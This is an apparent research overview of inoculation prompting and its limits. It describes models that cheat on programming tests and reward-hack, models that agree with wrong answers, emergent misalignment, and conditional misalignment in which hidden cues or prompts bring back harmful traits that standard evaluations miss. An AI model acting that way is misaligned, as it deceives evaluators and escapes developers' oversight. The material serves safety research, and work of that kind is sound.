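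Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, put the idea into a formula. Suppose we can score how strongly a model shows a trait. If training makes the model match the training answers, then

change in the score without the prompt = k × (score of the training answers − score with the prompt before training).

The number k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. For example, suppose the training answers score 80 for flattery, the original model scores 10, and k is 1.

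| Instruction during training | Score with it before training | Change | Score at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +70 | 80 |
| Mild request for flattery | 50 | +30 | 40 |
| Strong request | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Excessive request | 90 | −10 | 0 |

In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1. The formula also explains how a model can fail to learn something useful. When the training answers were playful and empathetic and the prompt asked for playfulness, the prompt also made the model more empathetic before training, and the model then learned little of either trait. When the unwanted trait was brevity, the model avoided it and still learned to be playful.

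This method deliberately creates a mismatch between training and deployment. Such mismatches usually do harm, as when a user leaves out metadata that a model has always received. The method can only work if the model behaves differently when the prompt is missing. If the model ignored the prompt, it would learn the trait as fully as in the first row of the table.

The formula doesn't cover every case. None of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried made Qwen 2 7B cheat on programming tasks before training, yet some still protected it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often fail to produce any, possibly because the original model refuses. A prompt might make a behaviour a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a test.

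The model may also learn the trait but connect it to the prompt, which corresponds to a low k. The trait would then stay out of ordinary answers but remain in the model. The model could also connect useful behaviour to the prompt.

### How well it works

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented this broader change. The models still wrote insecure code, probably because the prompt described general malice rather than the coding habit.

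The training prompt "You are malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, but "You are evil" had much less effect. A prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the bad behaviour did not reduce misalignment.

Wichers and colleagues tested four unwanted traits: cheating on programming tests, agreeing with wrong answers, writing toxic replies, and relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the programming test, every training solution just returned the answer needed to pass the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the fine-tuned model wrote more correct programs than the original model, even though it had trained only on these cheating solutions. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

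Prompts that produced more of the trait before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Early experiments also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

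In a test published in November 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried inoculation on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in this test, where the model generated its own attempts with the prompt in place. When the researchers instead added the prompt to finished attempts and fine-tuned the model on them, misalignment remained, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. After the test, Anthropic began using inoculation in Claude's training.

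### The trait can come back

Tan and colleagues already found that the trait was still in the model. They gave several new system prompts to their inoculated models, which had been trained on insecure code. "You are evil" brought the broad misalignment back, and "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight more models in the same way and found that even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could produce misaligned answers. Up to 31% of answers were misaligned, depending on the prompt. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code. They call the effect conditional misalignment, because the model behaves badly only when the input contains certain cues.

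In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, and so did the test questions. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time.

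With the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90% across training runs, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. The original instruction doesn't mention Hitler, so the model must have learned that connection during training. This fits better with the model attaching the trait to the prompt than with it having nothing left to learn. A different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, prevented the persona from appearing unless the test prompt was very similar to it.

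Models may be less affected by training on text they wrote themselves. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the exact training prompt, 12% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when it had written the trivia answers itself, and 22% when another model had. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped in a similar test.

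Anthropic's models trained on their own attempts and reasoned before answering, and these differences may partly explain its better results. But Anthropic tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90% reduction doesn't show how they would behave with it.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Conditional misalignment can also occur without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations. In standard tests, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked it to put its answers into a Python template that resembled the training data, 25% were misaligned.

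The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with no system prompt, so it leaves out the cues that make the model misbehave. Asking them more often wouldn't help. Even if one test prompt in a hundred contained the Python template, the overall rate of misbehaviour would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.65%, which a developer could easily overlook.

A developer who uses inoculation knows the training prompt, and can test the model with that prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite. These tests don't cover every possible cue, as the truth-seeking prompt showed. Testing is even harder if bad examples entered the training data by accident, because the developer doesn't know what those examples have in common.

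### Clean examples with varied prompts

If every training example includes the inoculation prompt, the model gets no examples of how it should behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues proposed stratified inoculation, which adds such examples, in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (September 2026). The method requires a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

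The clean examples get many different prompts. Some are neutral, some state unrelated facts, some ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and some tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated each clean example about five times, so that clean examples made up a quarter of the training.

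They tested six pairs of traits, such as answering in French (wanted) and in capitals (unwanted), or giving historical background (wanted) and dangerous sports advice (unwanted). In all six, when the prompt didn't ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation. This was also true for kinds of prompts not used in training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

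Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached also helped, but less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement. The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. When they were ordinary English answers, the model hardly learned to answer in French. The worst mistake in choosing clean examples is to include a bad one, so a developer should leave out doubtful cases.

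A model trained only on clean examples still showed less of the unwanted trait across the different prompts, but it needed 20 times as many clean examples. Stratified inoculation also doesn't stop the model from obeying a direct request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. Replacing half of them roughly halved the trait under that prompt.

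They also tried adding a password to the inoculation prompt, so that a deployed system could remove the password from users' messages. The correct password produced much more of the trait than wrong ones did, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) later found that variants of the password could bring the trait back.

### Words invented for training

An invented word might make a better label than an English one, because ordinary prompts are less likely to resemble it, but it can't make bad behaviour less surprising until the model knows what it means. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore began by teaching a model the meaning of a new token. They trained the 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of artificial documents in which the new token names a special quarantine mode, and AI systems behave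 badly in that mode and normally outside it.

After some ordinary conversation training, the model was fine-tuned on risky advice with a system prompt that put it in a particular mode. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the token was absent.

| Training and test prompt | Risky-advice questions | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
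| Learned word, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Learned word, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Learned word, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Learned word, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave misalignment rates of 0% or 2%, so the cues alone didn't cause the misalignment. Using the same training prompts without the artificial documents didn't reduce misalignment, which suggests that the meaning the model learned from the documents mattered. But the English word "quarantine" was enough to undo the benefit on risky-advice questions, so the new token didn't isolate the behaviour.

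The wanted traits partly survived. O'Brien and colleagues had rewritten the risky advice in several styles. The model carried German and Shakespearean English over to other questions about as well as it did after plain inoculation prompting, but it carried over capitals and poetic style less well. Plain inoculation also led to less risky advice and did about equally well on the other misalignment tests.

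The method's results also depended on the model and the training setup. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it improved a 550-billion-parameter model mainly on the broader tests. Using six times as many documents made the results worse. When O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward only dangerous advice, the learned word kept misalignment low in every run, while plain inoculation failed in at least one. When they also rewarded following formatting instructions, plain inoculation did better.

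In November 2026, Africa and Holmes proposed a version that needs fewer resources and uses a new token that they remove before deployment. They first freeze the model and train only the numbers that represent the token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then fine-tune the model as in stratified inoculation, with the token as the entire prompt for bad examples. Once the token is removed, no text that a user types can produce it.

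The removed token was compared with stratified inoculation on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. When a user typed the English inoculation prompt, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned after stratified inoculation, but at most 8% were with the removed token. These figures exclude cases where the original model already followed the prompt or where no model showed the trait.

Africa and Holmes also tried 21 typed prompts, including the English inoculation prompt, translations of it and look-alikes of the token. Some made the answers much more dangerous than the original model's for medical advice, but none did for sports or finance. An automated search that used the model's weights found prompts that brought back much of the trait in two of the three models.

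Two of the models kept the wanted trait, historical background, at least about as well as they did after stratified inoculation. The third, OLMo, gave historical background in 15 to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. Another method sends what the model learns from bad examples to separate parameters, then deletes those parameters. It usually left less of the unwanted trait than the removed token did, but on the sports task one model gave historical background in 13% of its answers, down from 89% with the removed token.

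Removing the token hides the trait but doesn't delete it, so the trait returns when the token is put back. Removing the token also can't help when the trait appears without any cue. In a test where users proposed wrong answers to maths problems, Qwen agreed with 29.8% of them after training without inoculation, 27.4% when the token was used in training and then removed, and 17.7% after stratified inoculation.
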